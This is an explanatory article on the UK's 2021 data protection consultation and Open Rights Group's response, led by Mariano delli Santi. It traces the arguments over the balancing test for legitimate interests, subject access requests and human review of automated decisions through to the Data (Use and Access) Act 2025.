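# Mariano delli Santi and Open Rights Group on the UK's 2021 data protection reform, "Data: a new direction"

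## What did the government propose in 2021, and who is Mariano delli Santi?

*Data: a new direction* was a public consultation on reforming data protection law in the United Kingdom. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) ran it from 10 September to 19 November 2021, in the first year after Brexit took full effect. DCMS proposed to loosen many of the rules that the country had kept from the European Union. Open Rights Group (ORG), which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, opposed the plans in a long written response. Its legal and policy officer, Mariano delli Santi, also wrote and spoke against them under his own name. Two bills failed before Parliament passed much of the reform as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act).

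### The law before the reform

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. It took effect in May 2018, and the UK, then an EU member, passed the Data Protection Act 2018 to supplement it. When the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the UK kept the regulation as domestic law, with small adaptations, under the name UK GDPR. Ministers could then propose changes to it that did not need EU approval.

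Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, such as a hospital with patient records or a supermarket with loyalty card data. A controller needs a lawful basis for every use, and Article 6 lists six. The person may have consented, or the controller may need the data to perform a contract, meet a legal obligation, protect somebody's life or carry out a task in the public interest. The sixth basis, legitimate interests, is the most flexible. It lets a controller use data for its own purposes or somebody else's, unless the rights of the people the data is about outweigh those interests. The controller must weigh the two itself, in a step called the balancing test.

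Even with a lawful basis, a controller that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, a principle called purpose limitation. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Data*, a post that delli Santi signed in December 2021, gives the example of a Covid-19 test. The swab can show whether someone is infected, but nobody may pass the DNA on it to a pharmaceutical company for commercial use. People also have rights they can exercise themselves. The best known is the subject access request, which lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, handles complaints and can fine offenders.

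Brexit left the UK outside the EU, which restricts sending personal data to non-member countries unless the European Commission has made an adequacy decision. This is a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the UK in June 2021, three months before the consultation opened, and warned that it might withdraw the decision if British rules moved too far from the EU's, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government introduces data reforms legislation to Parliament* (2022).

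### What the government proposed, and why

In its consultation paper *Data: a new direction* (2021), the UK Government complained mainly about uncertainty in data protection law. It argued that parts of the law were "unnecessarily complex or vague" more than three years after it took effect. Some definitions had little case law or guidance behind them, and both could take years to develop. Cautious organisations therefore left data unused that they could lawfully have used, or asked people for consent when they could have relied on another lawful basis, which burdened both the organisations and the people they asked. The pandemic had shown that public bodies and companies could share data quickly and to good effect, but also that it was hard to work out the right way to do so in a hurry.

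This diagnosis had support outside government. The Royal Society (2022), the UK's national academy of sciences, told DCMS that the regulation left substantial room for interpretation, so many organisations erred on the side of caution. It accepted that caution was sometimes legitimate, but thought it could also restrict data sharing and hold back innovation. One could agree that the rules were unclear without accepting the government's remedy, and much of ORG's response relied on this distinction.

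The UK Government presented the reforms as modest. It wrote that the principles, rights and enforcement mechanisms of the UK GDPR "remain sound", and that an organisation that complied with the existing law would still largely comply with the new one. It estimated the net benefit at £1.04 billion over ten years and thought it "perfectly possible and reasonable" to expect the UK to keep its adequacy decision.

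The proposals filled five chapters:

- On innovation, DCMS proposed a statutory definition of scientific research, a separate lawful basis for it, and looser rules on re-using data. It also proposed a list of legitimate interests that would need no balancing test, and considered removing Article 22, which restricted significant decisions taken by automated means alone.
- On business burdens, it wanted to replace fixed duties with a flexible "privacy management programme". Organisations would no longer have had to appoint a data protection officer (an independent in-house adviser on the law) or write a data protection impact assessment (an account of the risks to people) before high-risk uses. The same chapter floated a fee for subject access requests and fewer consent banners for cookies.
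- On trade, it proposed a more flexible, "risk-based" approach to deciding which countries could receive data from the UK.
- On public services, it proposed wider data sharing, more openness about the government's use of algorithms, and simpler rules on police biometrics.
- On the ICO, it proposed a new board and a duty to have regard to economic growth and innovation.

Not all of the proposals were deregulatory. In a ministerial statement on the day the consultation opened, UK Parliament's *Data: a new direction* (2021), the data minister John Whittingdale also raised the possibility of higher fines for nuisance calls. In its first reaction, *Why on earth is the Government mucking about with our privacy laws?*, Open Rights Group dismissed the tougher penalties as a "fig leaf" for a regime that would judge uses of data by their commercial viability.

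### Open Rights Group and delli Santi

ORG was founded in 2005 and claimed more than 20,000 active supporters at the time of the consultation. It both campaigns and litigates. By 2021 it had taken part in litigation against UK data retention and mass surveillance. It had also recently won a challenge to the "immigration exemption", a clause of the Data Protection Act 2018 that let the authorities withhold data rights from people in the immigration system.

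Delli Santi is a lawyer. He has a law degree from the University of Milan and a master's in IT law from the University of Tartu in Estonia, and had worked as legal counsel to technology start-ups, according to a speaker's biography from the conference organiser GRC World Forums. Open Rights Group's *Mariano delli Santi* records that he had also been data protection officer for Volt Europa, a pan-European political party. DCMS proposed to make that post optional. At ORG he works on litigation and political advocacy, much of it about online advertising and the UK's divergence from EU law. He has also advised the government as a member of a group on inclusion and privacy for its One Login identity service.

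The consultation response has no personal byline and presents its views throughout as ORG's, so its arguments belong to the organisation, whatever part delli Santi had in drafting them. ORG's later papers for Parliament do name him. Delli Santi (2024), in *Data Use and Access Bill*, briefed the House of Lords on the bill that became the 2025 Act, and delli Santi (2025), in *DUA Bill*, gave evidence on it to the Commons "on behalf of Open Rights Group".

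In 2021 delli Santi wrote several blog posts for Open Rights Group, whose campaign page *Stop Data Discrimination* lists them under his byline. On 22 September he wrote about mothers and children, on 13 October about NHS patients, and on 1 December he summarised the response. The September post, since retitled *The Data Grab Bill will harm mothers and children*, discusses Bounty, a marketing company for new parents. The ICO had fined it £400,000 for sharing the data of more than 14 million people with credit reference and marketing agencies. Delli Santi argued that the new list of legitimate interests would make such sharing lawful. He added that, because Bounty had passed the data to 39 organisations, a mother who wanted to trace hers might have to pay a fee to each of them, and then to whoever had bought the data next.

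He continued to criticise the reform in 2022. In May, delli Santi (2022) explained on the website The Citizens how it would allow people's data to go to the highest bidder. When ministers confirmed their plans in June, he told the reporter Ross Kelly, in *Data Reform Bill*, that "these irresponsible proposals will endanger consumers" and risked an expensive break with the EU. When the first bill arrived in July, he objected to Computer Weekly that under its list "an interest will be considered legitimate even if it is harmful".

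ORG's campaign exaggerated when it told supporters that the government planned to "scrap" the GDPR. The consultation paper proposed to amend it. Edward Machin, a privacy lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought the first bill favoured business too much, but he still described the bill to Computer Weekly as "nips and tucks rather than a full facelift". ORG's consultation response is more careful than its campaign and is a better guide to its objections to each change.

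### How the response argues

Open Rights Group (2021) submitted its response on the closing day. The response follows the order of the consultation paper, and its table of contents lists 31 questions. ORG answered none from the chapter on public services, and warned that silence on a question did not mean approval. Each section opens by summarising the government's plan and ORG's concerns. ORG kept the official headings and added its own in brackets to "supplement and challenge" the department's framing.

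| Chapter | The government's title | ORG's title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reducing barriers to responsible innovation | Undermining the right to data protection |
| 2 | Reducing burdens on businesses and delivering better outcomes for people | Reducing transparency and accountability |
| 3 | Boosting trade and reducing barriers to data flows | Boosting data laundering |
| 4 | Delivering better public services | (not answered) |
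| 5 | Reform of the Information Commissioner's Office | Undermining independent oversight |

DCMS asked respondents to answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Open Rights Group chose "strongly disagree" in each of its first eight answers, which covered research, the re-use of data and the list of legitimate interests. It repeatedly argued that there was no evidence of a problem in the law, and that if people did find the rules confusing, plain guidance from the ICO would help them more than new legislation, without reducing anyone's protection.

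One of the document's three general criticisms is that the reform would weaken legal standards and open loopholes. For example, ORG thought the proposed lawful basis for research would let researchers who now rely on consent switch to the new basis, and the people studied would lose the power to refuse or withdraw. Researchers who rely on the public interest would no longer have to show any public interest. A company that relies on legitimate interests could skip the balancing test by calling its project scientific.

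ORG also argued that the reform would disempower individuals. Its main example, apart from automated decisions, was the subject access request. DCMS was considering a small fee, a cost ceiling like the one in freedom of information law, and a lower threshold for refusing requests. The government was concerned about the time and money organisations spent on requests. ORG responded that people must be able to exercise a fundamental right free of charge, and that someone who has to explain a request may decide not to make it.

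The last charge was that victims would lose remedies and independent oversight. Under the proposals, a person would have to complain to the offending organisation before going to the ICO. This rule works badly when data have passed through a chain of brokers and the victim cannot tell which of them to complain to, as in the Bounty case, though it is reasonable for a dispute with a bank or a shop. ORG also feared that the regulator would become less independent, because ministers would set its priorities and could change the Commissioner's salary without a vote in Parliament.

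### From consultation to Act

DCMS received 2,924 responses, 2,240 through its survey platform and the rest by email. The responses are a poor measure of public opinion because respondents chose themselves and campaigners were organised. ORG published a guide with model answers, *Data: a new direction Consultation Guidance*. In its *Data: a new direction* response (2022), the UK Government cautioned that the answers did not necessarily represent the UK public.

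The consultation responses affected the outcome. Most respondents to the research questions wanted a statutory definition of research, which ORG had advised against, and the government went ahead with one. But most agreed with ORG that finding a lawful basis was no barrier to research, and ministers dropped the proposed separate basis. They also dropped plans to charge a nominal fee for access requests and to remove Article 22 outright.

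ORG was dissatisfied with the process and in June 2022 organised an open letter from more than 30 civil society groups. In *Data the Wrong Direction*, its analysis of the government's plans, it accused DCMS of choosing which stakeholders to hear. The department counted over 40 roundtables with academics, industry and consumer groups, but the number of meetings does not settle a complaint about whom officials invited.

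The legislation then took three years:

- **17 June 2022:** DCMS published its response to the consultation.
- **18 July 2022:** The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. That autumn a new secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, promised "a truly bespoke, British system of data protection" instead, and the bill stalled.
- **March 2023:** A revised version, the No. 2 Bill, replaced it. Bird & Bird's *UK data protection reform* (2023), a law firm's guide, expected it to take until the end of the year to get through Parliament.
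- **4 July 2024:** The general election came before the No. 2 Bill had passed, and it fell.
- **23 October 2024:** The new Labour government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Many of its changes go back to the earlier attempts, as the law firm CMS noted in CMS's *UK government proposes significant changes to data law*.
- **19 June 2025:** The bill received Royal Assent. The government brought the 2025 Act into force in stages that ran into 2026.

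## Why did ORG want to keep the balancing test for legitimate interests?

The balancing test is the last part of the assessment a controller must make before relying on legitimate interests. The controller first identifies the interest, which can be commercial. It then has to show that using the data is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. Finally, it weighs the interest against people's rights. A use of data can be necessary and still fail the balancing test. For example, a clothes shop has a legitimate interest in catching thieves, and a camera in the fitting rooms may be the only way to catch some of them, but the customers' privacy plainly outweighs the shop's interest.

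### The proposed list

In 2021, the UK government department DCMS proposed to drop the balancing test for a fixed list of purposes, which ministers could have updated by regulations. A controller with a listed purpose would still have had to show that its use of data was necessary and proportionate. The test would have stayed for all other purposes, and DCMS considered keeping it for children's data even when the purpose was listed. DCMS pointed to Singapore, which had defined certain uses of data, such as debt recovery and employment, as legitimate interests.

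The consultation paper suggested nine purposes, and ORG objected to most of them individually:

| Purpose on the proposed list | ORG's objection |
|---|---|
| Reporting crimes or safeguarding concerns to the authorities | Other lawful bases cover it |
| Statutory public messages and health and safety messages from non-public bodies | Other lawful bases cover it |
| Network and system security | Passes the test easily |
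| Safety of products and services | Passes the test easily |
| Keeping databases accurate and free of duplicates | Passes the test easily |
| Internal research and development, or "business innovation purposes aimed at improving services for customers" | Too vague |
| Audience measurement cookies "or similar technologies" | Covers uses that worry people |
| Detecting and correcting bias in AI systems | None specific to it |
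| Pseudonymising or anonymising data for security | None specific to it |

The government wanted the list because it had heard that organisations were afraid of the balancing test. It explained in 2022 that some worried about the time needed to complete and record an assessment, while others feared getting the balance wrong and being investigated by the ICO. Asking for consent felt safer, but people who receive too many requests agree without thinking, which is known as consent fatigue. The marketing industry was pleased with the plan, and its trade body, the Data & Marketing Association, credited its own lobbying for the promise of more clarity about legitimate interests.

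### ORG's objections

Open Rights Group called the introduction of any list "problematic", but it gave different reasons for different purposes. It thought an organisation reporting a crime or passing on a public health message could already rely on a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. This is true of police forces and councils but less convincing for private bodies. A shop or charity that suspects a crime often has no legal duty to report it and no official task to perform, so legitimate interests may be the natural basis.

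Other purposes, such as network security, would easily pass the balancing test as long as the controller was doing something basic. ORG concluded that responsible companies did not need the exemption, and that irresponsible ones would use it to cover "much less anodyne activities". The government could reply that even an easy test takes time and frightens small firms, and that skipping it harms nobody when the result is certain, but the result is certain only if the purpose is narrow.

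ORG's argument was strongest on "business innovation purposes", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any new use of customer data. What companies do under it will also change after Parliament has approved the list. ORG noted that European data protection regulators had cited similar phrases as examples of poor practice in their guidance on transparency.

DCMS had promised that necessity and proportionality would still apply. ORG answered that these do not protect people unless somebody also weighs their rights. A camera in a fitting room, for example, may be necessary and still intrude on people's rights. A proportionality requirement might have stopped the worst cases, but DCMS did not explain how a company could judge proportionality without considering the harm to people, which is what the balancing test is for.

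A company that skipped the balancing test would also have had to do it at the first objection, when it was already using the data. People can object to a use of their data under legitimate interests, and the controller may refuse only if it has a compelling reason that overrides their interests, rights and freedoms. ORG thought that leaving the test until then would increase the burden on business, and companies might have reached inconsistent results. It preferred an assessment beforehand, because a company that considers the effect on people at the start can still collect less data or add safeguards. The earlier assessment is also the only one that covers people who do not know about a use of their data, because they will never object to it.

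ORG also rejected the argument from consent fatigue. It blamed the fatigue on manipulative design ("dark patterns") and wanted the ICO to act against companies whose consent requests did not meet the legal standard. Otherwise, it warned, online advertisers that failed to obtain valid consent could switch to legitimate interests. ORG cited research in which only a small fraction of people would have agreed to tracking if the cookie banners had complied with the law. Researchers at the University of Oxford took a similar view in their own response, calling excessive banners "a symptom of non-compliance". ORG favoured a signal, set once in the browser, that websites would have to obey, and complained that corporate lobbyists had long opposed it.

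ORG overstated what DCMS had proposed on cookies. It quoted "cookies or similar technologies" without the words "audience measurement" before them, and then discussed tracking for advertising. The listed purpose was to measure audiences to improve web pages. Cookie banners come mainly from a separate law, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which DCMS proposed to change in another chapter, so the list on its own would not have removed most banners or let advertisers place tracking cookies without asking. This weakens both ORG's warning and the government's claim that the list would relieve consent fatigue.

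ORG proposed instead to make organisations publish their legitimate interest assessments, with clearer guidance and stronger enforcement from the ICO. Publication would let outsiders find bad assessments without waiting for an investigation. But it would do little to help small firms that are afraid of making a mistake, and might well make them more afraid.

### The Experian example

ORG used the case of Experian, a credit reference agency, to show what effect the list could have. Lenders consult such agencies before granting credit, and it is hard to live a normal life in the UK without appearing in the agencies' files. Experian holds data on about 51 million people, practically every adult in the country. It also has a marketing unit. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Experian Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a profile in the unit's main database could contain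 up to 13 known facts about a person and up to 370 predictions about their circumstances and behaviour. The credit reference business supplied the names and addresses of about 25.1 million people in the database, and Experian also used its data to help match records and build the predictions.

Experian relied on legitimate interests for this. Its interest was commercial, and the GDPR's preamble accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. Experian could argue that it needed credit reference data to make its lists more accurate, although the ICO suggested that it could obtain public information separately for marketing. The ICO thought Experian failed the balancing test because people had no real choice about their credit data and would not expect to find it in a marketing database. Experian said that people benefited from more relevant advertising, but the ICO gave this little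 weight because they had not agreed to the profiling that made it possible.

In October 2020, the ICO issued an enforcement notice ordering Experian to stop using credit reference data for direct marketing and to send a privacy notice to everyone whose data it had obtained from somebody else. Experian also had to stop any processing for which an objective assessment did not come out in its favour.

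ORG then imagined the same company under the proposed list. An irresponsible controller could say that more relevant advertising improves customer service and call its profiling "business innovation". It would need to show that the credit data were necessary for this purpose, but it would no longer have to consider that people had no choice and did not expect the profiling. The wording did not specify whose customers had to benefit. Experian's customers were the businesses that bought its marketing services, and it had no direct relationship with most of the people in its database. The list would have removed the ground on which the ICO had attacked Experian's assessments, although the duties of fairness and transparency would still have applied, so not everything Experian did would have been lawful.

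Experian had already appealed when ORG wrote, and it largely won. In February 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed that the use of credit reference data was sensitive and that the scale of the processing would surprise people. But it found that the ICO had not understood how little of the data Experian used for marketing. For most purposes this was only name, address and date of birth. A separate service used some credit information to remove people from mailing lists for loans they would probably not get, which the judges thought useful. They concluded that the worst likely outcome for anyone was a marketing leaflet, and that people who wanted to know about the processing could follow links from their lender's privacy notice. The ICO's own witness also weakened its case by accepting that part of his written statement was "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse".

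Experian lost on some points. It had sent no privacy notice to about 5.3 million people, which was a breach. In the past it had also relied on legitimate interests to use data that its suppliers had collected with consent, and the tribunal did not accept this as lawful. The tribunal replaced the ICO's notice with a much narrower one about data from public registers.

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal and lost again in *The Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024). By then it accepted that the order to stop using credit reference data for marketing no longer stood, but it still wanted Experian to redo its legitimate interest assessments. The Upper Tribunal refused, because the ICO's argument depended on the processing being intrusive, opaque and harmful, and the lower tribunal had rejected all three claims. It did say that the lower tribunal's decision was neither well structured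 nor particularly well reasoned. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* did not dispute the result, but called it "a pretty long way from the spirit of transparency" behind the GDPR.

ORG's example is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2021. ORG presented Experian's marketing as something the balancing test had stopped, but in the end the test stopped very little of it. The case still gives some support to ORG's preference for judging each use on its facts. The judges decided it by examining what Experian did with the data and how that affected people, and a company with a listed purpose would not have had to ask those questions. They also said that a company must carry out the balancing test before it treats direct marketing as a legitimate interest. But the government could cite the same case, because the regulator and two tribunals took three and a half years to settle whether one large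 company had done its assessments properly. Smaller companies had some reason to find the test daunting.

### What other respondents wanted

The ICO's position was milder than ORG's. In its *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021), it shared the government's concern about consent fatigue and supported, in principle, measures to make the lawfulness of processing easier to establish. It observed that the list would move the balancing test from companies to the government and Parliament. The ICO thought this could help small organisations, since the government probably understands the effects of data use better than they do. But it considered the purposes on the list too broad for anyone to apply the test in advance, and wanted to know the nature, context and detail of each. It also asked how the list would affect the right to object. ORG quoted the ICO's warning about broad purposes but not its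 support for the general idea.

According to the law firm B P Collins, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, also worried about losing the test's protection. It suggested a limited list that the government would update over time.

The other responses to the UK Government were mixed. Some supporters wanted a longer list that included everyday business activities such as human resources and fraud detection, but many supporters asked for precise definitions to prevent misuse. Opponents wanted organisations to keep considering each case and feared a loss of public trust. Nearly everyone who answered the question about children wanted to keep the balancing test for children's data.

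### From nine purposes to recognised legitimate interests

In June 2022 ministers shortened the list. They said it would at first cover a small number of carefully defined activities, probably crime prevention, reporting safeguarding concerns and other important public interests. Bias correction in AI would still need a balancing test, and the business purposes did not appear. This addressed ORG's strongest objection, because a company like Experian could no longer have used "business innovation" to avoid the test.

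The 2025 Act follows the same approach. RPC's *ICO launches consultation on DUAA's new recognised legitimate interest*, a law firm's note, describes recognised legitimate interests as a new lawful basis, separate from the old one. It covers processing that is necessary for crime prevention, safeguarding vulnerable people, responding to emergencies, national security, or helping another body with a public interest task authorised by law. Controllers must still check that the processing is necessary, but they don't have to carry out a balancing test.

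In 2021, ORG had treated crime reporting and safeguarding mainly as purposes that needed no exemption, but by 2025 its criticism centred on them. Delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, told MPs that the bill would let organisations pass data to the state without considering what people expected or how it would affect them. The bill also removed police officers' duty to record why they looked at data in a police database. He called the combined effect "quasi-unconditional data sharing" and predicted that people would avoid digital identity services if they feared their data might reach the Home Office for immigration control.

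"Quasi-unconditional" is too strong, since necessity is a condition. But ORG's 2021 objection about necessity applies here too. Handing over a whole customer file may be necessary for an investigation and still seriously harm an innocent person, and an organisation relying on the new basis does not have to weigh that harm.

The 2025 Act also lets the Secretary of State amend the list, including by adding to it, despite ORG's objections. When the government announced this power in 2022, ORG objected that ministers could use it to create new lawful grounds. Ministers would make any change through a statutory instrument, a type of regulation, and the government promised that Parliament would scrutinise it. Delli Santi replied in 2025 that the House of Commons had not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. He wanted limits that a court could enforce. He also cited a House of Lords inquiry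 in which European stakeholders worried that the power put the UK's adequacy decision at risk.

The new basis has not ended the uncertainty that the government complained about. Organisations that use it don't have to weigh interests, but they do have to work out which of the listed interests applies to them. The ICO consulted on draft guidance in August 2025, and its *Consultation on our draft recognised legitimate interest guidance summary of responses* reports that when a public body asks a company for data, some respondents did not know which of the two could rely on the new basis. Others did not know what to do if several of the listed interests applied, or whether all of them allowed data sharing. People who answer a consultation on a draft tend to be the ones with questions, and better guidance can answer these.

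### Consent for training commercial AI models

In his February 2025 evidence, delli Santi also asked Parliament to restrict the ordinary legitimate interests basis. He argued that AI companies were wrongly using it to train commercial models on personal data without consent, and that a purely commercial interest could not justify such a risky use. He contrasted the ICO's tolerance with the response in the EU, where Meta had paused its plan to train AI on users' data and X had agreed to suspend its use of such data. His amendment, which is not in the 2025 Act, would have barred developers from relying on legitimate interests unless they released the model's code, parameters and datasets free of charge for anyone to use, study, modify and share. The balancing test would still have applied to these open models.

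The amendment fits badly with ORG's argument in 2021. ORG defended the balancing test then because it let organisations judge each use in its context, and opposed deciding whole categories in advance. The amendment would have decided a whole category in advance, this time against the companies. It also treated models differently depending on how developers release them, which is a poor guide to how much the training harms people's privacy. A developer that had trained a model on personal data would have had to publish those data to meet the condition about datasets.

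## Why did ORG want human review of automated decisions kept and widened?

Data protection law covers both the data that developers use to train software and the decisions that software makes about people. The main rule on such decisions was Article 22 of the UK GDPR. DCMS considered removing it in 2021, while ORG wanted to keep and extend it.

### What Article 22 covered

Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The 2025 Act keeps this description of the effects, and the regulator's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives examples of how it applies to automated decision-making (ADM). Refusing a visa or setting a tax bill has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one, but recommending a film usually does not.

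In practice the article banned organisations from automating a significant decision about a person unless automation was necessary for a contract with that person, legislation authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. Stricter conditions applied to sensitive information such as health data. An organisation that relied on a contract or consent also had to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These rights are usually called the right to human review.

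The article applied only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so if a member of staff took part, the person affected could not demand a review under it. If a bank's software recommended refusing loans and an employee confirmed hundreds of these recommendations a day without opening the files, each refusal would still be a human decision on paper.

The ICO treated a rubber-stamped decision as an automated one. It advised that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But Article 22 did not define how much human involvement was enough, and a rejected applicant cannot see how long an employee spent on the file.

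### The case for removing it

The idea of removing Article 22 came from the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (TIGRR), a group of three Conservative MPs led by Iain Duncan Smith, which reported to the prime minister in June 2021. The taskforce argued that the article made it costly and impractical to automate routine work, because an organisation had to keep a manual process running for anyone who objected. It also objected that the article could block an automated system that made better decisions than people did, yet did not apply to a biased or inexplicable algorithm as long as a person reviewed the output. The taskforce preferred to ask whether the use of data served a legitimate or public interest.

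DCMS consulted on the recommendation without committing to it. If adopted, it would have let organisations automate significant decisions on any ordinary lawful basis, subject to the rest of data protection law. DCMS itself complained mostly that the terms "solely" and "similarly significant" were unclear. It also suspected that human review might become impractical as the number of automated decisions grew.

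Respondents confirmed to the UK Government that the terms were confusing. They did not know how much human involvement put a decision outside the article's scope, and they said the significance of an effect depended heavily on context. Their confusion was a good reason to define the terms but a weak reason to abolish the right.

### ORG's reply

Open Rights Group argued that safeguards should become stronger as organisations automate more. It described the existing duty under Article 22 as light. The article applied only to significant decisions made without human involvement. An organisation that made such decisions had to tell people about them, give them a simple way to request human intervention or challenge the decision, and check regularly that its system worked as intended.

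ORG's description left out the most restrictive part of the article. Before any of those duties arose, an organisation could automate a decision only if one of the three exceptions applied. ORG also did not discuss the cost of keeping staff available for reviews. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and 2 per cent of the applicants object, somebody has to reconsider 2,000 files, which is a real expense, although some of those applicants will be right.

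ORG proposed to extend the article to partly automated decisions because of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much. An employee with full authority to overrule a credit score may still hardly ever do it, because checking the score takes time and an employee who wrongly overrules it will have to explain why. The applicant then gets neither an independent human judgement nor the right to ask for one. TIGRR had noticed the same weakness, that a human reviewer does not make a bad algorithm good, but drew the opposite conclusion.

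ORG stated this proposal only briefly and left important details unclear. Almost every office decision now involves some software, so "partly automated" needs a limit. ORG also did not say whether organisations would need one of the three exceptions for these decisions, or would only have to offer a review afterwards. Requiring an exception could have stopped a hospital from using diagnostic software to help its doctors unless one applied. A right to review would have been more practical, but a second employee who sees the same score may trust it just as much. Review would have worked best where the person affected could supply new information.

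ORG also asked the ICO to clarify in guidance how much human involvement the law required and which effects were significant. This more modest request directly addressed the government's complaint about uncertainty.

### The Amsterdam cases

ORG's evidence that Article 22 helped people came from lawsuits against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, many of them British, sued both in Amsterdam under the EU's GDPR, from which the UK had copied its own Article 22.

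In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers who had complained that an algorithm dismissed them. Open Rights Group presented this as a victory over automated firing, but it did not mention that the judgment was by default. Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges accepted the drivers' account without hearing the company's.

In March 2021, the same court rejected a similar claim from other drivers, which Uber did contest. It accepted Uber's evidence that employees had investigated the drivers and made the decisions. ORG left this ruling out, although it cited the Ola judgment from the same day.

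The Ola judgment supported ORG's case better. The court found that Ola had deducted money from a driver's earnings by an automated decision without human intervention. It ordered the company to reveal information about the profiles it kept on drivers, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile" that it used in allocating work.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of Uber's victory. It held that Uber had dismissed some of the drivers by automated decision, because its employees had played little more than a symbolic part. It also ordered both companies to tell drivers more about how their systems allocated work and set pay. ORG's example was therefore stronger in 2023 than when it wrote. But the two courts disagreed about whether the same review process at Uber was real, so the government's complaint that "solely" was unclear also had some basis.

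The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over the treatment of drivers in France. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it shut the account permanently. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

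The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine. It called the amount disproportionate and said its policies include human review, according to a Reuters report, Euronext's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

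### How drivers got their evidence

A driver who loses his account usually does not know what the company's software recorded about him. Open Rights Group pointed out that Uber drivers had used subject access requests to collect evidence of unfair dismissal and of fraud accusations that the group called racist. Ola drivers had used such requests to uncover deductions from their pay, and people with gambling problems had used them to find out how betting companies profiled their behaviour.

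This is why ORG thought the plans for subject access requests threatened the same people who needed Article 22. DCMS wanted to make it easier for organisations to refuse people whose real purpose was something other than seeing their data or checking how it was used. A driver who wants evidence for a dismissal claim could easily fall into that group. Employers had a reasonable complaint, since a former employee can use a request to put pressure on them in a dispute, and searching years of emails is expensive. ORG answered that organisations could already refuse requests that were malicious or meant to harass them.

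ORG also thought a cost ceiling would reward bad record-keeping. An organisation that collected too much data and stored it badly would reach the ceiling soonest, and could then refuse to answer requests. ORG did not accept the comparison with freedom of information law, which has such a ceiling, because that law opens public bodies' records to everybody, while a subject access request concerns a person's own data.

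On fees, ORG cited the European Commission's impact assessment for the GDPR, which found that charges in some member states contributed to people's feeling that their rights were not effectively guaranteed. The GDPR made requests free in principle. ORG added that a 2020 Commission review found no evidence that requests were too burdensome. That review covered the EU as a whole, so it does not rule out a heavy burden on particular British organisations.

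ORG won most of this argument. Ministers dropped the fee in 2022. The two failed bills would have let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, but the 2025 Act keeps the old threshold for refusal. It does confirm that an organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data.

### From a ban to safeguards

The UK Government reported in 2022 that the "vast majority" of respondents opposed removing Article 22 and described human review as a key safeguard. Some feared that removal would damage the UK's reputation as a trustworthy place to automate decisions. Ministers decided not to remove the article but said they would recast it as a right to specific safeguards instead of a general prohibition. This was a compromise between the positions of ORG and TIGRR. People would keep human review, and organisations would no longer need an exception for most automated decisions.

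Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles:

- Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
- Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law requires or permits the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The article also bars these decisions if the organisation relies on a recognised legitimate interest.
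- Article 22C contains the safeguards. The organisation must inform people about the decisions, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D gives ministers powers to change how the rules apply. They can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful human involvement and which effects count as significant. They can also add safeguards, but they cannot amend Article 22C itself. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

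The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* by Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

Separate rules cover the police and the intelligence services. Under the 2025 Act, a police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A service would apparently avoid the rule even if nobody used that opportunity, which is the weakness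 ORG and others saw in the old Article 22.

### The ICO's draft guidance

Draft guidance from the ICO (2026), open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May 2026, sets a demanding standard for meaningful human involvement. The ICO expects a reviewer to assess each decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, and understand the system's logic and limitations. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked, and designing the system does not count either. A manager who reads data from a clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

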